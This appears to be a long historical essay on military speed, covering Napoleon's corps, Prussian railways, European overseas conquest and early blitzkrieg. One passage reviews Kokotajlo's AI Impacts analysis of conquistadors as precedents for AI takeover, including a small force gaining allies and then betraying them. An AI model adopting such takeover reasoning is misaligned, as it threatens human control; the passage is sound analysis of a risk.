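The idea of dividing an army on purpose owed much to a manual on mountain warfare that Pierre de Bourcet, who ran the French staff school at Grenoble, wrote around 1771. He advised generals to spread their columns over 25 to 30 miles, so that the enemy had to guard every point, and then to reunite at one of them before the enemy could. Bourcet thought this dangerous on open plains. The French army kept the manual out of print to hide it from foreign officers, but Napoleon read and reread it as a young artillery lieutenant, according to *Innovator or Imitator* (Wasson, 1998).

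Napoleon applied the idea on a much larger scale. In March 1800 he made the army corps a permanent unit, with two to four infantry divisions, its own cavalry and guns, and support troops. In 1805 one corps had 41,000 men and another about 14,000, according to The National Interest's *What Napoleon Can Teach Western Land Forces About Winning Hybrid Wars*. A corps could expect to hold off an entire enemy army for at least a day, and Napoleon kept its neighbours within a day or two's march.

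On campaign each corps took its own road behind a screen of cavalry. The corps that met the enemy fought to hold it in place while the others marched towards the gunfire, if possible arriving on the enemy's flank or behind it. Any corps could do either job, so Napoleon did not need to know exactly where the enemy was before he set out.

Separate roads also made the army faster. Based on Bret Devereaux's estimate of the road space a brigade and its wagons need, 200,000 men on a single road would form a column about a hundred miles long. Each French corps gathered food from its own strip of country. The army that marched to the Danube in 1805 carried just eight days' rations, which officers issued only when the enemy was close. Living off the land spared the French long wagon trains, but it worked only while they kept moving through rich farmland.

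The Austrian and Russian armies of 1805 had no permanent unit larger than a regiment, and their officers had little practice moving large formations together. The French had just spent two years on the Channel coast training in brigades and divisions for an invasion of England that never took place.

### Ulm and Jena

In 1805 Austria, Britain and Russia joined forces against France. Austria sent its largest army to Italy, where it expected the main French attack. Another 72,000 Austrians under Archduke Ferdinand and General Karl Mack moved into Bavaria to wait for about 70,000 Russians. General Mikhail Kutuzov's Russian troops, marching from Poland, averaged about six miles a day.

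Some 200,000 French soldiers began crossing the Rhine in late September, in seven corps with a cavalry reserve and the Imperial Guard, on a front of almost 140 miles. Cavalry and one corps feinted through the Black Forest, straight towards Mack. The rest passed to his north, averaging 30 kilometres a day, and from 2 October they swung south to the Danube behind him. Two corps went on towards Munich to block the Russians.

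Mack could not locate the main French force, so he stayed in his strong position at Ulm. The French nearly let him escape by leaving only one division, under General Dupont, on the north bank of the Danube, where 25,000 Austrians ran into it. Dupont's men counterattacked so hard that the Austrians did not get away before the French closed the gap. Mack surrendered on 20 October, 26 days after the campaign began. The website The Napoleonic Wars gives 60,000 prisoners, which probably includes detachments that the French caught outside the town.

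The French, most of them on foot, covered thirty kilometres a day, slightly more than the Mongols averaged in their western campaign of the 1230s. The French kept up this pace for only a few weeks, so the comparison favours them. Kutuzov's men were covering about ten kilometres a day.

Napoleon then took Vienna, and on 2 December he beat the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz. Marshal Davout's leading division marched 140 kilometres in just over 48 hours to reach the battle. Austria made peace before the end of the month.

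Prussia had stayed out of the war but chose to fight in the autumn of 1806, while the Russians were still far away. Napoleon hurried to reach the Prussians before the Russians did. According to FORCE India's *Napoleon and the Advent of the Operational Art of War*, relays of wagons carried the Imperial Guard 550 kilometres in less than seven days. On 8 October about 180,000 French troops entered the hills of Thuringia in three columns, close enough together to face an attack from any side.

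Six days later, at Jena, Napoleon attacked part of the Prussian army, believing it was the main force. About twenty kilometres to the north, at Auerstedt, Davout's corps of about 27,000 met the main army, which was roughly twice as large. The corps held on through the morning and then drove the Prussians from the field. Marshal Bernadotte's corps was within reach of both battles but fought in neither. Davout won without the support from neighbouring corps that the corps system relied on, so his troops deserve as much credit as the system. French soldiers were in Berlin eleven days after the battles.

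### How Napoleon's enemies caught up

After Jena, Prussia rebuilt its army by opening officers' careers to commoners, training reserves, and creating a General Staff of selected officers who studied war and drew up plans in peacetime. Prussia gave the staff a legal basis in 1814, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Austria adopted army corps in 1809 and beat Napoleon at Aspern that May, although he won the war two months later at Wagram. Russia had corps by 1812. Krepinevich estimated in The National Interest that the other armies needed at least a decade to compete with the French army. Napoleon's lead lasted eight years counting from Ulm to the autumn of 1813, or thirteen counting from the order of 1800, so roughly a decade is a fair estimate.

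The wars in Spain and Russia hurt France for reasons that had little to do with rivals copying its army. In 1808 Napoleon put his brother on the Spanish throne. Guerrillas attacked French couriers and foraging parties, and a British army under Wellington held out in Portugal. The French had to spread out to control the country and find food, so they could seldom stay concentrated. At the peak they had more than 300,000 men there.

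Napoleon fared far worse in Russia. The Russian armies retreated instead of fighting an early battle near the frontier, and his men could not live off such thinly farmed country. According to Michael Leggiere's *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, 600,000 men invaded in 1812 and 93,000 came back. More than half of those who returned were Austrians and Prussians. The French also lost 180,000 horses.

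The spring of 1813 gives some support to the view that distance and guerrillas beat Napoleon, and that no enemy ever learned to counter his way of fighting. Prussia had changed sides, and Napoleon met the Prussians and Russians in Saxony with a newly raised army. At Lützen on 2 May, he had 145,000 men against 88,000 and came within hours of surrounding them. He won again at Bautzen on 20 and 21 May. But he had too few cavalry to pursue a beaten enemy. He also lost more men than the allies did, about 22,000 at Lützen and 22,500 on the second day at Bautzen alone. With 90,000 men sick, he agreed to an armistice in June.

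The allies used the pause to change how they fought. They had noticed that Napoleon could command only one army at a time, so they planned to refuse battle with him in person and fight his marshals whenever they found them alone. This was the Trachenberg Plan, which History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* dates to 12 July and Leggiere calls the Reichenbach Plan. Austria had now joined the allies, and they formed three armies of mixed nationality: 220,000 men in Bohemia, 105,000 in Silesia and 140,000 in northern Germany. If Napoleon advanced on one, it would retreat and draw him after it while the other two attacked his flanks and supply lines.

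The allies departed from the plan in August, when the Bohemian army attacked Dresden, found Napoleon there and lost. But his marshals lost several battles that summer when he was not with them. *Napoleon's Gamble in North Germany 1813* also blames Napoleon for weakening his main army by repeatedly sending large forces under poor commanders to take Berlin. In October the allied armies closed in on him at Leipzig, as his corps had closed in on Mack. They had more than 300,000 men against fewer than 200,000, and they drove him out of Germany.

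The Russian campaign probably did most of the damage to Napoleon's power, since without it Prussia would hardly have dared to change sides. But he rebuilt his army within months. Under the Trachenberg Plan, the allies avoided meeting him in battle until they had enough men, which denied him the quick, decisive battle that might have split the coalition. This countermeasure did not require them to produce a better general than Napoleon.

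### Timetables and the telegraph

Prussian officers were slow to see the use of trains. According to a pamphlet of 1836, an army corps would need twenty days to cover 52 miles by rail and only sixteen on foot, because early trains carried so little. In 1850 Prussia called up about half a million men to intimidate Austria and sent many of them to the frontier by rail without a proper timetable. Regiments lost their equipment, and men arrived at stations where there was no food. The Austrians moved their own troops smoothly by rail. France sent an army to Italy by train in 1859. Prussia's rivals thus used railways in earnest before Prussia did.

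The difference lay in peacetime planning. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the General Staff in 1857, had sat on the board of the Berlin–Hamburg railway and invested his savings in it. Under him the army began practising with trains in 1859, and in 1864 he created a railway section in the staff. *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley, 2022) describes a commission he added in Berlin in 1866, which paired an officer with a trade ministry official. The officer gave military trains priority, and the official kept the officer's demands within what the railways could do.

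An army going to war first mobilises, calling up reservists and equipping its units, and then concentrates, moving those units to the frontier. In Prussia each corps drew its men from its own district, so reservists did not have far to go. The telegraph cut the time for sending out the mobilisation order from five days to one. The staff then gave each battalion its own train, which kept the men and their equipment together to the frontier.

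Moltke compared the two countries' railways in *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, dated 2 April 1866, when war was close. Prussia had five lines to the border and could concentrate its forces in 25 days, while Austria had one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to gather 200,000 men there. Moltke worried less about the Bavarian army than about a Bavarian railway, which could save the Austrians about fifteen days.

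Austria began to mobilise on 21 April, and Prussia followed about three weeks later. Between 16 May and 5 June the Prussians moved 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons by rail. The Austrians took about six weeks over the whole process, twice as long as the Prussians. The single railway was one reason. Another was that the Austrian government feared revolts among its many peoples and stationed regiments far from their home provinces, so that soldiers would not have to fire on their neighbours. Reservists therefore had to cross the empire to join their units.

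The five lines ended at points spread along 300 miles of frontier, so Moltke's army, now 254,000 strong, entered Bohemia in three parts and had to unite there. On 3 July, near Königgrätz, two of them attacked 240,000 Austrians from the front, and the third arrived during the battle and attacked the Austrian right flank. By Kelley's figures, Austria lost 24,000 men and Prussia 9,000. A major reason for the difference was the Prussian needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that fired four times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders.

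The Prussians were not especially quick past the frontier. Their telegraph links broke down, and Moltke sent orders by rider. Supply trains piled up behind the army with nobody to unload them, and 18,000 tons of provisions went to waste. Many of the men who fought at Königgrätz had eaten nothing that day. Moltke gave his troops a day of rest instead of pursuing the Austrians. He was fortunate that Austria soon asked for terms.

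### France in 1870

After 1866 the railway section rehearsed for a war with France. Its first exercise, in 1867, took 32 days, and the next year's took 24. By 1870 the plan needed 20. France declared war that July. Six lines carried northern German troops to the frontier, and three more carried troops from the southern states, which had become Prussia's allies. Weapons and Warfare reports that nearly 400,000 men arrived in eighteen days.

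France had about as much railway for its size as Prussia did. It had no equivalent of the line commissions, and several departments of the war ministry gave orders to the railway companies at once. The French also mobilised and concentrated at the same time. One brigadier arrived and could not find his brigade, and regiments left for the frontier half full while reservists crossed the country to their depots and then set out to find their regiments.

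Napoleon III, the first Napoleon's nephew, expected 400,000 men within a fortnight. According to *French Mobilization in 1870* (2013), his war minister, Edmond Leboeuf, had warned him that even 250,000 would be difficult. According to Weapons and Warfare, however, Leboeuf promised 350,000. By 1 August 1870 the French had 262,000 men at the frontier, including non-combatants. The Germans had 384,000, excluding non-combatants.

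France had better weapons in some respects. The French Chassepot rifle had about twice the range of the needle gun, and at Gravelotte on 18 August it helped the French inflict some 20,000 casualties while losing about 12,000 men. But the French were outnumbered by then and fell back into the fortress of Metz, where the Germans trapped them. France also had a far stronger navy, which blockaded the north German coast, but *Comparisons of the Armies* explains that French commanders shelved a planned landing because of new coastal guns and about 90,000 garrison troops. Germany's better artillery partly offset the French advantage in rifles, but the French never made up for their late start. On 1 September the Germans defeated the last French field army at Sedan and captured the emperor.

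That took less than seven weeks from mobilisation. The fast start shortened the war but did not end it. A new republican government refused to give in and raised fresh armies, the Germans had to besiege Paris, and the war lasted another five months. German supply had again broken down, and by mid-October one army had only about twenty of its 2,000 wagons left. Kelley attributes the early success partly to luck, because the armies marched at harvest time through some of Europe's richest farmland and fought many of the first battles within forty miles of the border.

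### What the winners asked for

Napoleon raised his demands after almost every victory. He took Venetia and the Tyrol from Austria after Austerlitz, and about half of Prussia's territory after Jena. He went on to take the Spanish throne, more of Austria in 1809, and the Dutch and German North Sea coasts in 1810. Austria went to war with him again in 1809 and 1813, because each peace left it with more to recover. It offered to mediate during the armistice of 1813 and joined his enemies when the talks failed. That November the allies suggested a peace that would have left France its frontier on the Rhine. Historians doubt the allies meant it, but Napoleon hesitated and the offer lapsed. In 1815 France returned to roughly its 1790 borders.

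Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, stopped sooner. After Königgrätz, King Wilhelm wanted to punish Austria and some of his generals hoped to march into Vienna, but Bismarck talked the king out of it. Prussia annexed several north German states and shut Austria out of German affairs, but took no land from Austria itself. This restraint helped Prussia in 1870, when Napoleon III expected Austria to fight beside him and it stayed neutral. Austria had little to win back, and Russia had also threatened to mobilise if Austria did, as RealClearHistory's *French Chaos in Franco-Prussian War Costly* (2022) recounts.

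The peace of 1871 was harsher. The new Prussian-led German Empire took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France and demanded five billion francs. The settlement made Germany the strongest state on the continent, but it could still be called limited because Bismarck wanted nothing more in Europe. He spent the next two decades keeping France without allies. After he left office in 1890, France and Russia reached a military agreement. In 1918 Germany lost its monarchy and the territory it had taken from France, but it remained a single state.

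### Everyone gets a timetable

France copied the Prussian staff system in the 1870s and began to build railways to match. *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell, 1992) reports that the public works minister, Charles de Freycinet, included in his plans nearly 8,000 kilometres of track that would double as a covert military network. Germany kept building too. Moltke told the German parliament that the staff preferred railways to forts because one more line across the country would save two days in assembling an army, according to *The Rise of Rail-Power* (The Spectator, 1916). Despite the rivalry, from about 1900 France bought a third of its locomotives from Germany, whose factories were cheaper and faster.

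Prussia's lead in railway mobilisation probably lasted about twenty years, though no war between the great powers tested it after 1871. By 1914 every great power had a general staff and railway plans, and Germany's plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready. German trains delivered the armies to the Belgian frontier on schedule, but from there the men had to walk. The defenders had wrecked track and bridges, and the Germans grew more tired as they outran their supplies. The French were retreating into country where their own railways still worked. Their commander, Joseph Joffre, moved troops by train from the eastern frontier to the Paris region, and in September he stopped the Germans on the Marne. Each side then tried to get around the other's open northern flank, but the other arrived in time to block it, until the trenches reached the sea.

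## European ships and steamers in overseas conquest, 1500 to 1914

Europeans and their overseas descendants controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and about 84 per cent in 1914, according to the historian David Fieldhouse, who gave no source for the figures. The economic historian Philip Hoffman recalculated them in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He got almost the same number for 1914 and between 36 and 51 per cent for 1800, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia they actually ruled. The totals include Europe itself, which is 8 per cent of the land, and former colonies such as the United States. Even if both are excluded, nothing else in military history comes as close to lasting dominance over the world.

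Speed partly explains how Europeans, who were never a single power, conquered territory overseas. From about 1500, European ships could reach distant coasts and land men where they chose, and from about 1840 steamers extended that advantage up rivers. Away from the water, Europeans were often no faster than the people they fought, and they relied on local allies, disease or better guns.

### Portuguese ships in the Indian Ocean

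Europe's first overseas advantage came from putting heavy guns on sailing ships. War galleys had to be light because men rowed them, and Krepinevich explained in The National Interest that they could not mount cannon heavy enough to shatter a ship's timbers. Sailing ships could carry such cannon, and because they had no rowers to feed, they could also cross an ocean.

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, and within a few years the Portuguese were seizing ports and selling merchants protection from attacks that came mainly from the Portuguese themselves. Their most successful commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had only about a thousand soldiers. In 1511 he landed at Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, although the defenders outnumbered his men by nearly twenty to one. The Portuguese turned back war elephants with their pikes, took the city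 and immediately built a European-style fortress. Hoffman considers such forts virtually impregnable as long as ships could bring in food and men. In 1568 the fort at Malacca held out against a Muslim force ten times as large as the garrison and its allies.

An Asian ruler could bring a far larger army to any one port than the Portuguese could, but he could seldom stop their ships from reaching it. The Portuguese could also use the same few men at one port after another. A loaded sailing ship was slow, but it needed no roads, fodder or rest.

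The advantage did not extend inland, or even to all waters. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and Muslim galleys kept the Portuguese from controlling that sea. In *Power Over Peoples*, the historian of technology Daniel Headrick still credits Portugal's sailing ships with a century-long advantage in the Indian Ocean. Other Europeans did much to end it. English ships helped Persia take Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, in 1622, and the Dutch captured Malacca in 1641.

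### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

The Americas had no horses when the Spanish arrived. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, in the Andes, in 1532 with 167 men, about 60 of them on horseback. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantages were his horsemen's swords and lances and the discipline of his men, over half of whom had probably fought Native Americans before. Horsemen could scatter foot soldiers and cut them down. Pizarro surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor Atahualpa, then executed him even after collecting a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than six tons of gold.

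Horses were less useful against the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake. The defenders could remove the bridges in its causeways and shoot at attackers from canoes. Cortés entered the city peacefully in 1519, took the emperor hostage and built four brigantines, which were small armed galleys, so that he could not be trapped there. The next year the Aztecs destroyed the brigantines and drove him out. His men then built thirteen more about fifty miles away, and porters carried them to the lake in pieces. The new brigantines beat the canoes, ferried troops and cut off the city's food. The city fell in August 1521 after a three-month siege.

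These conquests interest people who study artificial intelligence because the attackers were so few. Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for the research group AI Impacts, wanted to know whether a small AI system could take over the world without godlike powers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place, only a moderate edge in technology and quarrels among its own members. Cortés, for example, was defying his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubted that the equipment alone explained the result, and thought that if Cortés had armed and trained 500 local warriors and gone home, they would not have taken all of Mexico. Kokotajlo guessed that the Spanish also had better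 strategy and diplomacy, learned in earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands.

Hoffman counts 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native American allies at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, so the Spanish made up little more than one per cent of the army. Their allies fought on land and in canoes, carried the brigantines and cut gaps in the causeways to let them through. Some historians therefore argue that Spanish technology hardly mattered and that hatred of the Aztecs decided the war. Hoffman replies that the Aztecs' enemies could not take the city by themselves and joined Cortés because his weapons could break the Aztec line, and their numbers could then exploit the gap.

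Hoffman's reply is convincing about the weapons, but it also means that no tiny force conquered Mexico on its own. Kokotajlo's later account fits this better. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given that June, described a takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so that a small force can grow as it goes. A reader of the transcript, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that native peoples were also looking for allies against one another. The city of Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, may have seen Cortés as a useful recruit. The outcome still favours Kokotajlo's account, since the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

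Disease is harder to dismiss as a cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed its ruler, so an inexperienced successor had to face Cortés a few months later. In the Inca Empire, an epidemic killed the emperor and helped start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. After readers pointed out the role of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

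Hoffman also plays down the role of disease. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, although Cortés could then replace dead leaders with men loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived to fight for three months. Smallpox probably had not reached the Incas when their emperor died, so it is unlikely to have killed him. Hoffman adds that Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity as the Spanish. That is a good reason to doubt that disease explains why Europeans, rather than someone else, conquered the Americas, but it does not show that Cortés could have won without the epidemic.

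Kokotajlo's best evidence that conquest did not require disease is Albuquerque, who had no help from plague or civil war and whose enemies sometimes had more cannon. But Albuquerque took ports, which were much smaller conquests than the empires Cortés and Pizarro took, so Kokotajlo should have kept his caveat about disease.

The same methods failed elsewhere, though Kokotajlo noted that the Americas had no other empires as large as those two. Asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around and died of starvation or something similar. The Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola, and Headrick lists Chile among the places where Spanish methods did not work. Native peoples on the North American plains acquired horses of their own and had the grass to feed them. By the late eighteenth century the Spanish found their firearms useless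 against Comanche raiders and offered trade in return for truces, much as Chinese dynasties had done with the steppe nomads.

Even in Peru the conquest was slower than Pizarro's first success suggests. In 1536 an Inca army of over 100,000 began a year-long siege of 190 Spaniards and their native allies in Cuzco, and Inca resistance lasted until 1572. The Spanish took power in both empires through speed and surprise. They kept it by ruling at first through local nobles and existing systems of tribute, because they did not speak the languages and had few settlers.

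### Steamers on the rivers

By the early nineteenth century Europeans seemed to have gone about as far inland as they could. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power Over Peoples*, Headrick cites the British defeat in Afghanistan, the very costly French conquest of Algeria and many failed attempts to enter sub-Saharan Africa. India was the great exception, and Headrick attributes Britain's success there more to tactics and organisation than to weapons.

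Sailing ships could not do much on rivers, where the water was shallow and the wind often failed. The East India Company, which governed British India, ordered several iron steamers for river work, and the *Nemesis* became the best known of them. Hall and Bernard's *Narrative of the Voyages and Services of the Nemesis* (1845), a history based on the notes of the ship's commander, reports that the Laird yard near Liverpool built the ship in three months. It was 184 feet long and nearly flat-bottomed, and it needed only six feet of water when carrying twelve days' coal, four months' provisions and all its guns. At sea the crew lowered two sliding keels and a rudder extension to make the flat ship easier to steer. Iron walls divided the hull into seven watertight compartments, which saved the ship when it struck rocks off Cornwall on its second day out. It was the first iron steamer to round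 the Cape of Good Hope.

The *Nemesis* reached China in November 1840, during the First Opium War, which Britain fought to win compensation for opium seized by Chinese officials and to open more ports to trade. The British had arrived that June with 48 ships and about 4,000 fighting men, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Hostilities*. On 7 January 1841 the *Nemesis* landed some 600 Indian soldiers near the forts at Chuanbi, which guarded the approach to Canton, then shelled the forts and blew up a war junk with a rocket. An estimated 500 or more Chinese died in about an hour, and 38 men were wounded on the British side. In March the *Nemesis* and five other vessels entered a shallow channel to Canton that the Chinese had believed closed to foreigners. In three days they captured six forts and destroyed nine junks, with three men wounded.

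Steamers could also tow big sailing warships into range regardless of wind or tide. In 1842 a British fleet fought its way up the Yangtze to the canal that supplied Beijing with food, with steamers towing the sailing ships that bombarded the shore. Cutting the canal helped Britain obtain Hong Kong, an indemnity and better terms of trade. Britain profited greatly from this speed, but it did not conquer China, and the Qing dynasty stayed in power.

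False reports also helped the British. Lin Zexu, the emperor's commissioner in Canton, gave no hint of a defeat in November 1839, and the emperor believed that his ships had won. The emperor understood the danger only in August 1840, when the British fleet reached the approach to Beijing. British communications were slow too. Authorities in India, not London, declared war, and without a telegraph a commander on the coast of China had to act largely on his own judgement.

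A British government report of 1847 put British combat deaths in the First Opium War at 69 and total Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Illness killed far more of the British than combat did. Their hospitals recorded 448 deaths in less than six months of 1840.

### Into the interior

Illness had also kept Europeans out of most of tropical Africa. Between 1823 and 1836, some 97 per cent of British troops in West Africa died or had to leave the army. By 1909–13 the death rate was under one per cent, according to Hoffman. The earlier figure includes men who left alive, so the two are not directly comparable, but the change was enormous. One of the main reasons was quinine, a drug from cinchona bark that can prevent malaria when taken regularly. Headrick counts it among the key technologies of the century, along with steamers, rifles and the telegraph.

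Quinine kept soldiers alive, and steamers and railways supplied them far from the coast. The telegraph let governments send orders in hours instead of months, and by 1870 a cable connected London with India. Better guns let small forces beat much larger ones. In 1893 the British South Africa Company sent about 700 Europeans with machine guns against 5,000 Ndebele warriors in what is now Zimbabwe. The Ndebele had rifles, but their casualties were more than thirty times those of the Europeans.

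The Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, combined most of these tools. In 1896 a British and Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener began moving up the Nile against the Mahdists, a religious movement that had taken the country from Egypt in the 1880s. Engineers built a railway of about 230 miles across the desert to cut off a long bend in the river, and trains carried gunboats in sections, as Cortés's porters had carried the brigantines. On 2 September 1898, after a campaign of two and a half years, about 50,000 Mahdists attacked Kitchener's 26,000 men across open ground, into fire from artillery, machine guns and modern rifles. The battle lasted a morning and killed about 11,000 Mahdists and 48 men on Kitchener's side. Kitchener's army had advanced more slowly than many armies on foot, and it won through firepower and supply.

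Two and a half years before Omdurman, Ethiopia had shown that a well-armed African state could defeat a European army. Its emperor, Menelik II, had bought tens of thousands of modern rifles and some artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. When Italy tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate, he gathered about 100,000 soldiers near the town of Adwa. On the night of 29 February 1896, fewer than 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops advanced on his army in separate columns that lost touch in the mountains. The next day, the Ethiopians defeated the columns one at a time and killed about 6,000 men. That October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

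Hoffman writes that by this time little held Europeans back in Africa except their own blunders, even against modern rifles. Italy certainly blundered at Adwa by letting its columns become separated, but armies had won with separated columns at Ulm and Königgrätz. The mistake led to such a heavy defeat because the Ethiopians had modern weapons and five times as many men. Their rifles protected Ethiopia for about forty years, but it had bought them and could not make the weapons that came next. In 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months.

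Holding a colony was often cheaper than taking it. Colonial governments worked through local rulers and kept a small force, much of it recruited locally or in other colonies, to put down revolts. Colonising French West Africa took only 0.29 per cent of France's annual budget. But the returns could be poor. Hoffman cites research showing that the British Empire made no profit between 1880 and 1912 and that taxpayers had to subsidise it.

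### European navies against one another

European states never held this kind of advantage over one another for long. France challenged Britain's command of the sea by adopting new technology first. It put steam engines and screw propellers into auxiliary ships in 1846, launched the first fast steam-powered battleship, the *Napoléon*, in 1850, and began an ironclad fleet in 1858. Britain responded each time. Its navy had already tested a screw steamer against a paddle steamer in 1845, and it launched the ironclad *Warrior* thirteen months after France launched its first seagoing ironclad, the smaller *Gloire*, in November 1859.

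Private inventors also joined the British response. Proposals for "shot-proof" ships rose from six in 1857 to more than 590 in the four and a half years after the navy decided in 1858 to build armoured ships. Krepinevich attributes Britain's recovery to its wealth, its ability to borrow, and France's need to spend heavily on land forces as well. Improvements spread quickly because several countries had the necessary factories. The French firm Schneider introduced steel armour in 1876 and nickel steel in 1889, and the German firm Krupp's better process of 1893 became the standard throughout western Europe.

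HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every other battleship, including the dozens Britain already owned, and so erased much of the British lead in older ships. Germany launched its first equivalent in 1908 and had partly offset Britain's new advantage by about 1910. Britain still had the larger fleet in 1914 because it kept building more ships than Germany. France gained even less from its early lead in submarines. It made much of the early progress in the late nineteenth century, but Germany used submarines to devastating effect in the First World War.

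Hoffman uses this rivalry to explain conquest overseas. He compares European politics to a tournament in which rulers spent enormous sums for the chance of winning territory or glory, while their subjects paid most of the costs. In the 1780s Britain spent about 12 per cent of its national income on war and France about 7 per cent, well over twice the share in China. The money went into gunpowder weapons, which had great room for improvement. Like Chase, Hoffman thinks constant war alone cannot explain Europe's progress. Armies in eighteenth-century India adopted new weapons quickly, yet most innovations came from Europe. He attributes Europe's progress to taxation and political incentives, which kept rulers spending on better weapons. He may be right, but so many conditions changed together in Europe that it is hard to test which mattered most.

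Whatever the cause, Europeans dominated for generations where opponents could not make these tools, and led for only a few years where they could. Ethiopia was an intermediate case because it could buy rifles but not make the weapons that replaced them. Japan moved from the first group to the second. An American squadron that included steamers forced it to open its ports in 1854, but it then built up its own industry and navy and destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905.

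### How the empires ended

The colonial empires stopped growing after the First World War, and by 1938 they had shrunk by one per cent. They collapsed after 1945, although the colonies had not caught up with Europe's industry. Headrick attributes this partly to the spread of weapons and tactics. From about 1900 colonised peoples acquired arms like those their rulers had used against them. Aircraft seemed likely to restore the European advantage, but insurgents learned to fight in mountains, forests and cities, where air power was less effective. Headrick concludes that "power over people is often ephemeral", even when power over nature lasts.

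Politics in Europe mattered at least as much. Two world wars had drained the colonial powers, and British voters made clear during colonial crises that they did not want to send troops or money abroad. Where settlers had become the majority, as in the United States and Australia, their descendants kept the land but governed it themselves. Elsewhere the European empires had almost disappeared by the late 1970s. Portugal, which had begun the age of overseas conquest, was among the last to leave. In April 1974 officers tired of thirteen years of war in Africa overthrew the government in Lisbon, and by the end of 1975 Angola and Mozambique were independent.

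## Blitzkrieg, 1939 to 1943

After the armies in the west dug in at the end of 1914, attackers slowly learned to break into a trench system, but they could not get far beyond it before fresh defenders arrived. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks supported by aircraft broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. Krepinevich pointed out in The National Interest that the British had made no plans to exploit such a quick success. In May 1940 the Germans broke through at Sedan in two days, reached the Channel within a week and defeated France in six weeks.

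Journalists called this way of fighting blitzkrieg, or "lightning war". Germany used it to take control of most of continental Europe by the end of 1941. By July 1943 the Red Army could stop it, and by May 1945 Germany had lost all the territory it had conquered.

### The method

*The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013), the main modern study of the 1940 campaign, defines blitzkrieg as the concentrated use of tanks and aircraft to confuse an enemy by surprise and speed, break through, and encircle him with long thrusts into his rear. Lone Sentry's *The German Armored Army*, a wartime publication of the US War Department, explains that Germany first stretched the defence by attacking Norway and the Netherlands to draw off the most mobile Allied reserves. The Germans then massed their tanks at one point, accepted the losses, and pushed through the gap at once.

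The main tool was the panzer (armoured) division, which combined tanks with artillery, engineers and infantry in lorries, all moving at the speed of vehicles. General Heinz Guderian, an early advocate of massed armour, had ordered radios for German tanks, so a commander could redirect a column on the move. Many French tanks had no radios. Dive-bombers did much of the work of heavy artillery, which an army in 1918 had needed days to bring up. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, considers these aircraft perhaps even more important than the radios.

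German officers also had unusual freedom to decide on the spot how to achieve the goals their superiors set, a practice that Citino (2011), in *The War Hitler Won*, traces back to Prussia. French reports took hours to reach headquarters and orders took hours to come back, so reserves often set off for places the Germans had already passed. Once tanks reached the telephone lines and depots behind the front, some French commanders could not give useful orders.

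Historians usually count about 2,400 German tanks at the start of the campaign against about 4,200 French, British, Belgian and Dutch ones, with roughly 140 divisions on each side. Krepinevich called the armoured forces roughly equal, which overstates German strength. A New York Journal of Books review of Lloyd Clark's *Blitzkrieg* notes that the French had the better tanks but divided them up to support infantry. German commanders considered their two lightest tank types obsolete.

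Most of the German army moved slowly. According to Weapons and Warfare, the two army groups that attacked in the west had ten panzer divisions, four motorised infantry divisions and 59 ordinary infantry divisions, so only about one division in five could keep up with the tanks. The others marched, and horses pulled most of their guns and supplies.

### Sedan and the drive to the Channel

The German plan sent the main attack through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Luxembourg and southern Belgium that the French thought large tank forces could not cross quickly. General Erich von Manstein had proposed this route, and the army adopted it only in February 1940. While other forces drew the best Allied troops into Belgium, seven of the ten panzer divisions would cross the river Meuse and drive to the sea behind those troops. General Ewald von Kleist led the advance with about 1,200 tanks. Guderian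 commanded the corps that had to cross the Meuse at Sedan.

In *The Cut of the Scythe*, Rothbrust (1988) used the corps's war diaries to reconstruct its advance. The corps set out on 10 May and had more trouble with traffic than with the enemy. Infantry divisions took roads reserved for the tanks, and late that night some units were still queuing in Germany. Kleist threatened drivers who broke the traffic rules with court martial and possibly death. A Belgian company at the village of Bodange held up the leading division for five and a half hours, but the Belgians left most of their other roadblocks undefended. The leading division covered 100 kilometres in two days, about the pace of infantry on a forced march. The corps reached the Meuse on 12 May.

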